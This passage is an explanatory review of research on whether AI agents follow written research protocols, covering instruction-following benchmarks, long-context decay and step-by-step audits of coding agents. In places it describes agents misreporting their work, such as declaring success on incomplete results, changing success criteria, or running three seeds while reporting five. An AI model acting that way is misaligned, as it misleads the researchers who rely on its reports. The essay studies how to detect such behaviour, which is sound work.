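# Whether AI agents follow a research method written into their prompt

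## What a methodology document is and what counts as following it

AI agents now spend hours or days on research tasks in which they search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and draft papers. An *agent* here is a language model that works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. People who delegate research to agents often include a written method in the instructions, such as a plan, protocol, checklist or handbook. A *methodology document* is any such text that sets out how the agent should do a task, and not only what the result should be. *Adherence* is how closely the agent does what the document prescribes and avoids what it forbids.

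Suppose a researcher gives an agent a two-page protocol. The agent must explore three approaches before choosing one, write the analysis plan before looking at the test data, run every experiment with five random seeds (starting points for the random number generator) so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result, and report every deviation. The agent then produces a paper whose methods section describes three approaches, an analysis plan written in advance and five seeds. That description alone doesn't establish that the agent followed the protocol.

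The paper can't settle whether the agent followed the methodology document, because the agent wrote the methods section too. The *trajectory*, which is the full record of the agent's actions and their results, might settle it. The file with the analysis plan should have an earlier timestamp than the first command that opened the test data. Each experiment should have five logs with five different seeds. The trajectory should show a real attempt at each of the three approaches, rather than one attempt and two paragraphs dismissing the others. Nobody can tell whether the list of deviations is complete without first checking everything else.

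*FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, gives examples of deviations: an agent may add experiments that nobody requested, change the success criteria, or declare success on incomplete results. These are hard to detect afterwards because the same agent does the work and reports on it. *PACE-SIMS* (2026), a laboratory study, illustrates the kind of record needed to detect them. An agent ran an 8.1-hour session of materials measurements from a short series of written prompts. The opening prompt barred it from consulting memories, past conversations or stored results on the same samples, before it had seen anything it could plan around. The researchers published the whole transcript with timestamps, so an outsider can go through it turn by turn.

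### Why the document is only advice

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how such a system works, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an example. The *harness*, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. A tool is a function the model can request, such as running a shell command or searching the web. The model either requests a tool or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user and the turn ends.

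In this loop, the methodology document is text in the prompt. Like the rest of the prompt, it influences what the model does next, but no part of the basic loop checks the agent's actions against it. If an agent stops after step 8 of 12 and reports that it has finished, the turn ends the same way as if it had completed all 12.

Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the model treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user needs a permission setting or a *hook*, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. Anthropic also advises users to keep each file under 200 lines, saying that longer files reduce adherence, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions.

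On a long run, hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. Harnesses usually handle this with *compaction*, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version, typically a summary, once it passes a certain length. Whether the agent still has the full protocol afterwards depends on where the researcher put it. According to a vendor's guide, Morph's *CLAUDE.md*, Claude Code re-reads its instruction file from disk after compaction but does not keep instructions that the user typed into the chat. So if a researcher pasted the two pages into the chat, the agent may by hour six be working from a summary of them, which may not mention five seeds.

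Some research systems move parts of a method out of the document and into the harness, through fixed experiment cycles, specialised agent roles or scheduled verification. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that such structure can make agents more reliable, but also makes it hard to separate what the harness contributes from what the agent can do. Adherence is hard to judge for the same reason. If the harness launches five seeds automatically, the experiment benefits, but the five logs are no evidence of whether the agent follows instructions.

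### The forms it takes

The simplest methodology document is a plan in the *system prompt*, the text a developer places before the conversation. A plan for fixing a bug might be to reproduce it, find the cause, write the fix and run the tests. Researchers have audited coding agents for compliance with such plans. Organisations also have *standard operating procedures*, which long predate agents. A refunds procedure might require the clerk to check the purchase date, ask for a photograph of the damage and pass any claim above $200 to a supervisor. A handbook collects many such procedures, and the benchmark HANDBOOK.md grades agents against a long rulebook.

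A *skill* is a folder with a file of instructions, SKILL.md, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure for restructuring the components of a web interface, which enters the prompt only when the agent comes across interface code. Until then, the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description. This saves space in the context window, but the agent may fail to follow the instructions because it never opens the folder.

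A *context file* is an instruction file in a code repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of each session. Many entries are facts about the project, but plenty are instructions on how to work. For example, the maintainers of one project added "Write tests for every change" and "Run tests before committing" under a heading marked critical.

The best-known methodology document for research is probably program.md, in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, set up a small language model for an agent to improve overnight. The human edits program.md, which Karpathy describes as "a super lightweight 'skill'", and the agent edits a single file of training code. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, so the agent can run about a hundred a night. According to a summary of the file, *karpathy/autoresearch*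 (2026), the agent should try an idea, run it, keep the change if the score improves and revert it if not. If a run crashes, the agent should make a few attempts to repair it and then give up. It should never stop to ask the human. The software vendor Verdent reported that users had made 9,600 copies of the repository within a month of its release.

This small project mixes advice with enforcement. The code enforces the time limit stated in program.md, so the agent's cooperation hardly matters there. But the rule against changing the evaluation code seems to be only an instruction, and Karpathy suggests that users "disable all permissions" before they start, which in practice means no approval prompts.

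Having the file's exact text also helps in judging whether an agent followed it. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, a news report in *Fortune*, writes that the file contains a criterion for when the agent should stop looping and report its results, but the file tells the agent never to stop. An agent that stopped after fifty experiments would comply with Kahn's description while violating the actual instruction.

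### How common and how long these documents are

The surveys so far count context files and skills in software projects. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex, but lengths varied widely. One bioinformatics library had a file of 21 lines, and an agent-tool project had one of 329 lines in 74 sections. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the files that the researchers coded by hand. The files also tend to grow. A typical edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three tools.

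In February 2026, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, screened 32,564 established projects and found configuration files for AI coding tools in 2,853 of them, about 9%. Of these, 90.6% had context files. Only 158 had skills, and 85.5% of the 601 skills consisted of an instruction file with no scripts or reference material. In October, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories and found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3%. The median set of instructions had 818 words, and the longest tenth exceeded 3,010. The sampling rules differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these numbers, but there is little doubt that use of these files increased.

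Zarzycki's census is also the best source on what the documents ask for. In it, 77.8% of the instruction sets prohibit something, and about half (49.7%) contain a rule on verifying work before declaring it done, which is similar in purpose to a research protocol. Of the individual directives, 74.0% come without a reason, so an agent often has no stated purpose to reason from when it meets a case the writer did not foresee.

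*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the earlier surveys describe the structure of context files and how they change, but don't measure whether agents follow them. The surveys also leave out research protocols, which could well be longer than the median context file and contain more steps whose order matters.

### Reading, doing, refraining and succeeding

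Reading a protocol, carrying out its steps, respecting its prohibitions and succeeding at the task are easy to confuse, but an agent can do almost any combination of them. In the opening example, the agent read the protocol if the two pages entered its context window. It carried out the steps if it wrote the plan and ran the five seeds, and it respected the prohibition if it stayed away from the test data until the plan was done. It succeeded at the task if the paper's conclusion is right.

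*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the gap. It presented the skills for 82 tasks in two layouts with the same content, either as one long file or as a short file that points to supporting files. With the split layout, agents opened 3.85 distinct skill files per run, up from 1.18, partly because there were more files to open. But the number of times agents visibly used the material, as judged with the help of a language model, also rose, from 1.33 to 3.92 per run. Successes rose by only 17 in 410 matched trials, about four percentage points.

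Steps and prohibitions differ in the evidence they leave. A completed step usually leaves something behind, such as a file, a log or a commit. Compliance with a prohibition leaves nothing, and to establish it somebody has to look through the whole trajectory for the one action that would break it. Some violations are also permanent. An agent that forgot the fifth seed can run it later, but an agent that has looked at the test data cannot un-look. (On the other hand, an agent that does nothing at all has a perfect record on prohibitions, which is why a score for those alone means little.)

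An agent can follow its method faithfully and still get a mediocre result, because the method itself may be mediocre. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent spend about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. Their workflow document required it to test one change at a time, keep the change if it beat the current best design, and revert it otherwise. The agent did so faithfully through roughly a hundred experiments. This rule is greedy hill-climbing, so if an idea needs two changes to improve the design, the agent reverts the first and never reaches the second. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on one small benchmark, and a later stretch of several dozen hypotheses brought little progress. On a large benchmark, the final design was usable but short of the state of the art.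 Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to this rule. That is plausible, but they had only one run, so they could not compare it with a run under a different rule.

An agent can also succeed without following the method. A coding agent might skip the tests it was supposed to run and still produce a working fix. A research agent might look at the test data, write an analysis plan to suit it, and report an effect that happens to be real.

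For the coding agent this may not matter much. Someone can run the tests afterwards, and if they pass, the fix is good however the agent arrived at it. Research results can seldom be checked this way, so the method is much of the reason to believe them. If an agent runs twenty independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent then reports only that one, the paper will look just like a paper based on a single planned analysis, and readers can't tell how far to trust the result without seeing the steps that were left out.

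Some research, such as Karpathy's loop, falls in between. Anyone can recompute the loop's score, so a reader doesn't need to take the agent's word for it. But the agent makes a hundred keep-or-revert decisions a night against the same validation data, so it will probably keep some changes that improved the score only by chance. Better evidence came from a test outside the loop. Kahn reports that Karpathy applied the 20 improvements from 700 experiments to a larger model and sped up its training by 11%.

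### How small lapses add up

A protocol has many requirements, and a single lapse can be enough to spoil the result. If an agent meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and the requirements are independent of one another, it meets all of them with probability

*P*(all met) = *p*ⁿ

If an agent follows each of 30 rules 98% of the time (*p* = 0.98, *n* = 30), about 55% of its runs would be fully compliant. At 95% per rule, the figure drops to 21%. For 90% of runs to be fully compliant, the agent would need to follow each rule about 99.65% of the time.

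Thirty is not an unusual number. In Zarzycki's census, instruction sets average about 57 statements, and on average a little over half of a repository's statements are rules. This share is rough because language models did the sorting, and not every rule applies to every task. The number of chances to break a rule also matters more than the number of lines, and it can be far larger. "Run five seeds" is one line, but it applies to every experiment. A ban on opening the test data applies to every tool call, and an agent that obeys it 99.9% of the time will complete 500 calls without a violation in only about 61% of runs.

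The assumption that rules fail independently is doubtful for agents. If compaction drops the protocol from the context, the agent may start to break several rules at once, which concentrates failures in fewer runs and leaves more runs fully compliant than independence would predict. If an agent follows each of thirty rules in 98% of runs, the share of fully compliant runs can be anywhere from 40%, if no run breaks more than one rule, to 98%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Success rates for individual rules therefore don't determine how often an agent follows the whole document, and measuring that requires counting the runs that comply with every rule.

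## Laboratory tests of the abilities a long procedure requires

An agent following a long protocol has to obey many instructions at once, keep obeying them as its context fills up, and carry out many steps in sequence without a mistake. If the protocol defines its own terms, the agent also has to apply those definitions where they differ from the usual ones. A weakness in any of these abilities could make the agent follow the protocol less closely as a long task goes on. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with artificial tasks that a program can grade. Models have improved so quickly that most scores from 2025 are out of date, but several patterns in the results have held up.

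### Many instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model must write a business report that includes every word on a list. They tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, and a program counted how many of the words appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly all the words on lists of up to about 150, then a smaller share as the lists grew longer. GPT-4.1's share fell steadily with list length, while the share for weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply almost at once and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

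The researchers also compared errors in the last third of each list with errors in the first third. Position hardly mattered on short lists. The bias towards earlier instructions peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions and shrank beyond 300, when models were missing words throughout the list.

These results led to a rule of thumb that models can follow 150 to 200 instructions, which is now out of date for this task. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that older models matched their earlier results, but newer ones included every word on lists of 500, so the company had to lengthen the lists. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy began to fall at about 750 words, and Claude Opus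 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000.

The same model, GPT-5.5, fails with far fewer instructions when they are harder and missing one counts as failure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints from a pool of 36, such as avoiding the letter "e", writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. With seven constraints, GPT-5.5 met all of them in fewer than half of its responses. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

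The gap between 5,000 and seven comes from differences in the kind of instruction and the grading. A required word has to appear only once, anywhere, whereas a ban on the letter "e" applies to every word. Arize also gave credit for each word separately. A report with 99% of the 5,000 required words still lacks about 50, so it would fail under strict grading, where a run must meet every requirement. Seven isn't a general limit either, because Vasileva's constraints are hard even one at a time, with an average pass rate of 71% for a single constraint. A research protocol contains both kinds of instruction. "List the software versions" is like a required word, and "run every experiment with five seeds" is more like the ban on "e".

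Vasileva found that a model's failures on different constraints were nearly independent, as the compounding formula assumes. But the formula gives far too low a result when applied to a pass rate averaged over models. With eight constraints, the average pass rate per constraint was about 41%, which would imply that fewer than one response in a thousand meets all eight. In fact, 5.7% did, presumably because the stronger models and easier combinations supplied most of the successes.

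In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) applied strict grading to easier rules. Five models wrote short essays under five fixed rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, plus a growing number of rules that required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
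| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 40 rules, 24% of Sonnet 5's essays followed every rule. If the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten, the larger number of rules alone would have reduced the share to only about 77%, so it also became less reliable on individual rules as more were added. Part of this decline may be due to crowding, since the essays had to fit more required words into a limited length. Writing the rules as a list, plain text, prose or a table made little consistent difference, although Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables at 40 rules.

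The evidence on whether the order of rules matters is mixed. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found that position had almost no effect, which fits the lack of bias on short IFScale lists. But all seven models in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) followed rules further down the list less reliably. Putting the most important rules first in a long protocol is an easy precaution, but it probably won't help much.

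### Long and growing contexts

A model may also neglect an instruction because it is surrounded by so much other text. Early work on this concerned retrieval. As Eliav recounts, Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models retrieved facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt more accurately than facts in the middle. In 2025, the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that performance varied as the input grew, even when task difficulty stayed constant.

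Retrieval has since become much more reliable. Eliav asked models about invented star systems, guilds and creatures described in texts of up to 512,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In texts of up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of questions correctly. At 512,000, Gemini 3.5 Flash still answered 93% to 100% correctly, depending on how the text was formatted, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% correctly.

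But Eliav's questions told the models which fact to look for, whereas an agent isn't reminded of the relevant rule each time it applies. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes this distinction, treating retrieval of a constraint as necessary but not sufficient for continuing to follow it.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how well agents with tools complete tasks as the amount of data in their environment grows. It used 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the data grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 runs per model at each size. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96% to 14.7%, that of GPT-5.2 from 72% to 21.3%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 64% to 17.3%.

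Some of the failures resembled mistakes that human assistants make. One agent was supposed to keep a file's column names but wrote its results under different names without ever opening the file. Another had to find all the products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It looked at the first 100, found no match and stopped, as if it had searched the whole catalogue.

Length alone doesn't explain all of the decline. Claude Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs with 128,000 tokens of data came to about 433,000 tokens, so it must have lost access to earlier text. That can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell to 21% at 128,000 tokens of data, because its window holds about a million. More data also means more work and more chances to make a mistake. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen,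 Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models many items of a kind they handle well one at a time, such as film reviews to classify. Accuracy fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that.

As the context grows, compliance with prohibitions may decline more than compliance with required steps. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules, which they read in a file on the second turn. Three rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Three of the four models with data for each rule showed this split, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed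 almost every rule throughout. Failures increased with the number of tokens in the context rather than with the number of turns.

One possible reason is that a model that has written the incident number in ten responses has ten examples to copy, while obeying a ban adds no such examples to the conversation. The result is worrying for a protocol that bars the agent from opening the test data. It may not fully apply there, because models habitually use bullet points in almost every long answer but have no comparable habit of opening test data.

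### Many steps in a row

An agent can make mistakes in carrying out instructions even when they are in its prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated these execution errors by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

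They first solved the compounding formula for the length of a task. If accuracy per step is a constant *p* and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps *H* that it can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance (*s* = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, but it would barely change the score on a benchmark of short tasks.

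In the experiment, accuracy per step wasn't constant. Qwen3-32B got nearly every first step right, but when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning, more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

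With an error-free history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones they made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were just as susceptible to it. The researchers attribute the effect to training, in which models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text before them, and a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

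Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each step without referring to their previous answers. Since today's agents mostly use reasoning models, self-conditioning may matter less than it did, at least on tasks this simple. Even without self-conditioning, an early error can harm a research run, because the agent may save a wrong number to a file and build on it for hours.

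Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. Without it, even the largest models in the study could not add more than six numbers in a single response with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may well have passed them.

A running total is also an easy case, since the additions could be done in any order. In most protocols, later steps depend on earlier ones. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), using written arithmetic procedures in which a step might, for example, multiply the results of two previous steps. Across 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download), the average share of correct answers fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy for Kimi K2.5, the largest model, fell by more than 55 percentage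 points. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, average accuracy fell by a further 24 points.

The scores provide little evidence about how well models follow protocols, because the models had to do arithmetic without a calculator and repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers. The types of failure are more relevant. In some failed runs the model gave no answer, in some it answered too early, and in some it wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained.

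### The dispute over supplied algorithms

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, seemed to show that writing down the method doesn't help a model with a problem it can't solve by itself. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at about eight disks. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point, even though they only had to carry it out.

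Critics objected that the test measured the ability to write very long answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 instead wrote a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Critics also pointed out that some of the original study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. That is a serious flaw in the study's broader claims about reasoning, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results, because that puzzle always has a solution.

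The programs show that the models knew the algorithm. In the disputed condition, however, they already had the algorithm and failed to execute it by hand. Nor does running out of room easily explain the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, long before the answer could have reached its maximum length. (The prospect of a very long answer might still have changed how the model went about it.)

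Later experiments suggest that the failures came from errors in carrying out the steps. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move each time, and the disks had random labels so that models couldn't recall a memorised solution. An accumulation of small random errors could explain the pattern of failures without assuming a collapse of reasoning.

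In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and split the work into separate calls. Each call contained only the current position of the disks and a request for the next move. With up to 12 disks, the model's error rate was at most 8% on every step. Errors this rare and scattered are easy to correct by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé report that Meyerson and colleagues had already solved the puzzle this way in 2025.

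Voting failed on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from the original study, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, and asking again mostly produced the same wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these steps by having the model plan several moves ahead and combining overlapping plans. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles of 323 moves in 80% of runs.

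The collapse at eight disks was therefore specific to early-2025 models working through the whole puzzle in one response. The uneven errors matter more to anyone writing a protocol, because if an agent consistently misreads an instruction, repeating the run will only reproduce the deviation. A different model might catch the error, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differed considerably from model to model.

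### Definitions that compete with what the model already knows

Many research protocols contain a *codebook*, a document that lists and defines the labels coders can assign to a set of texts. Suppose a codebook for newspaper articles defines a protest as a public gathering of at least 50 people who make a political demand, and an article describes 30 people with placards outside a town hall. This is a protest in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is too small to count under the codebook. A model that has read the word "protest" thousands of times may apply the ordinary meaning even though the prompt contains the codebook's definition.

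*Codebook LLMs* (2024), by Halterman and Keith, evaluates language models as measurement tools for concepts in political science, where this problem is common. Swapping the names of two categories while leaving their definitions in place can separate the influence of the definition from that of the name. A model will swap its answers too if it follows the definitions, but not if it relies on the names.

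This kind of error is hard to notice in normal use. Researchers often check coding by having two people code the same texts and measuring how often they agree. But two runs of the same model could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong, because both apply the everyday meaning instead of the codebook's. Comparing the model's labels with trained human coders' labels would reveal the problem, especially on borderline cases.

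Some codebooks are also very long, which combines this difficulty with the earlier ones. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, built a benchmark from tasks that require manuals of hundreds of pages with interdependent rules. One is clinical coding, which requires translating medical conditions into ICD-10-CM codes. They conclude that existing benchmarks, which usually need only a few steps of retrieval or inference, may overestimate how reliably models follow long procedures. Models have presumably seen many diagnosis codes in training, however, so a correct code doesn't prove that the model used the manual.

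### How research differs from the laboratory

Of these tests, only LOCA-bench and Gamage's experiment give the model tools, which can make a protocol much easier to follow. An agent that writes a loop to run five seeds doesn't need to remember to run each one, and the models that couldn't list every Hanoi move could write a program that did. In LOCA-bench, letting GPT-5.2 process the data with code raised its success rate at 128,000 tokens from 39% to 49%. The poor results for long execution are therefore most relevant to work that an agent can't easily script, such as judging 300 abstracts against inclusion criteria.

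The tests also leave out most reasons to depart from the procedure. Adding a number to a running total takes almost no effort, and skipping one makes the answer wrong. In research, running a fifth seed might take six hours, the budget might be nearly gone, and the user might be waiting for a finished paper. A paper based on three seeds also looks much like one based on five. An agent that could add two thousand numbers without a mistake might still stop at three seeds and report five, and the running-total test would not detect this.

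## Step-by-step audits of what agents carry out

An audit compares the agent's trajectory with the document step by step, so it can catch an agent that runs three seeds and reports five. Researchers published several audits in 2026. Some check whether agents follow short plans in the system prompt, and others check whether they follow skills. Nearly all the tasks come from coding or office work.

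The largest audit, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix known bugs in real software projects. The agents ran in SWE-agent, a harness whose system prompt contains a four-phase plan. Under the plan, the agent finds and reads the relevant code (navigation), reproduces the bug by writing a new test that fails because of it, patches the code, and validates the patch with new tests.

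A program assigned each action to a phase by fixed rules. For example, a new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the code, and as validation if it has. Running the project's existing tests counts as activity outside the plan. To check the program, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing its labels. The three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, with a *kappa* of 0.99. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

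### How the compliance score works

Liu and colleagues scored each run on three measures. For a plan with *m* phases, they are

phase compliance = (planned phases that occur at least once) / *m*

order compliance = (largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order) / *m*

phase fidelity = *m* / (*m* + number of kinds of activity outside the plan)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, that is, the cube root of their product.

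Suppose an agent starts by writing and running tests (reproduction), begins to read the code (navigation) only at action 5, edits it (patch) at action 8 and validates the edit at action 10. All four phases occur and nothing falls outside the plan, so phase compliance and fidelity are both 1. Navigation comes too late, but the other three phases are in the right order, so order compliance is 3/4. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

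Another agent reads the code, edits it and submits the result without testing it. Phase compliance is 1/2. Order compliance is also 1/2, because only two of the four phases occur. Fidelity is 1. The overall score is (1/2 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

That is a generous score for an agent that skipped half the plan. Extra work is penalized more heavily. An agent that follows the whole plan in order but also runs the existing tests gets a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93, so a sensible extra check lowers the score almost as much as starting in the wrong place. A phase also counts after a single action, however badly the agent does it. In a research protocol, an experiment with one seed would count the same as an experiment with five. The score therefore measures how well an agent kept to the outline of a method, and researchers usually want to know more than that.

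### Habits from training

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. All four were small or old by late 2026, so we can learn little about current agents from their exact scores. The experiments are still useful because the researchers changed the plan in seven ways and watched what each model did.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but also ran existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, especially on easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or did them out of order. Its high fidelity is less meaningful because it took only about 15 distinct actions per run, compared with 86 for Devstral-small, and so had fewer chances to do something extra. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

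The researchers then removed the plan and told the agents only to fix the issue. Most Devstral-small runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models mostly read the code and patched it. The models had evidently learned these approaches to bug fixing in training and used them when they had no instructions. Much of Devstral-small's good compliance with the standard plan may therefore be due to the plan prescribing what the model would have done anyway.

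We can distinguish following a plan from habit only if the plan includes something the agent wouldn't usually do. In another setting, the plan placed the patch before the reproduction test, but Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Its order compliance averaged 0.75 in the runs that fixed the bug, the same score an agent would get by always ignoring this change and following the rest of the plan. Devstral-small therefore seems to have ignored the new order almost completely in those runs. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, but it also did that without a plan.

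This matters for research protocols because many of them exist to override a habit. A model trained on thousands of analyses in which the author explored the data first may do so even when the protocol requires a written plan beforehand. Compliance with the ordinary parts of a protocol is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow the unusual ones.

### Removing and adding steps

When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced many bugs, but less consistently than with no plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. When the plan omitted validation, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught and corrected. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. A gap in the plan seems to suppress part of the learned routine that the model could otherwise use in full.

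So the models did respond to the document, though they didn't follow it closely. An agent given a research protocol that details the analysis but doesn't mention checking the raw data might likewise skip a check it would have made without the protocol.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 add little to this conclusion. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the harness could not execute, and the repeated errors ended the run. The same fault appeared in 413 runs when the researchers only added a summary of changes at the end of the plan. Its success rate fell sharply in both settings, but because the model could no longer use its tools, the drop is not evidence about whether the plan was good.

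For the other three models, the added summary made almost no difference. Another addition required the agent to run the project's existing tests before navigation and again after validation, which is good engineering practice. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests unprompted, and their success rates fell only slightly, probably by chance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, and the long test output at the start seems to have led it to work on setting up the test environment instead of finding the bug. This is the main evidence that a sensible extra step can hurt performance, but with DeepSeek-R1 excluded, it comes largely from one model and one step.

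### Reminders

Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. As a remedy, they tried reinserting the standard plan into the context every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs with the reminders.

However, compliance scores rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The researchers say that reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories. That could explain the difference between the two results, because looking through the wrong directory still counts as navigation and doesn't lower the score. Any reminder of the task might also have helped as much as the plan did, but none of the eight settings tests this.

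There was little sign that compliance falls as runs get longer. The correlation between a run's compliance and its size was very weak and, if anything, positive, and the model with the longest runs had the best phase compliance. But these runs are short compared with a research project that lasts days.

Repeating a four-phase plan adds almost nothing to the context. Repeating a 1,000-word protocol every five steps over 500 tool calls would add about 100,000 words, so a researcher would probably have to repeat a shorter version or repeat it less often.

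### Does following the plan lead to success?

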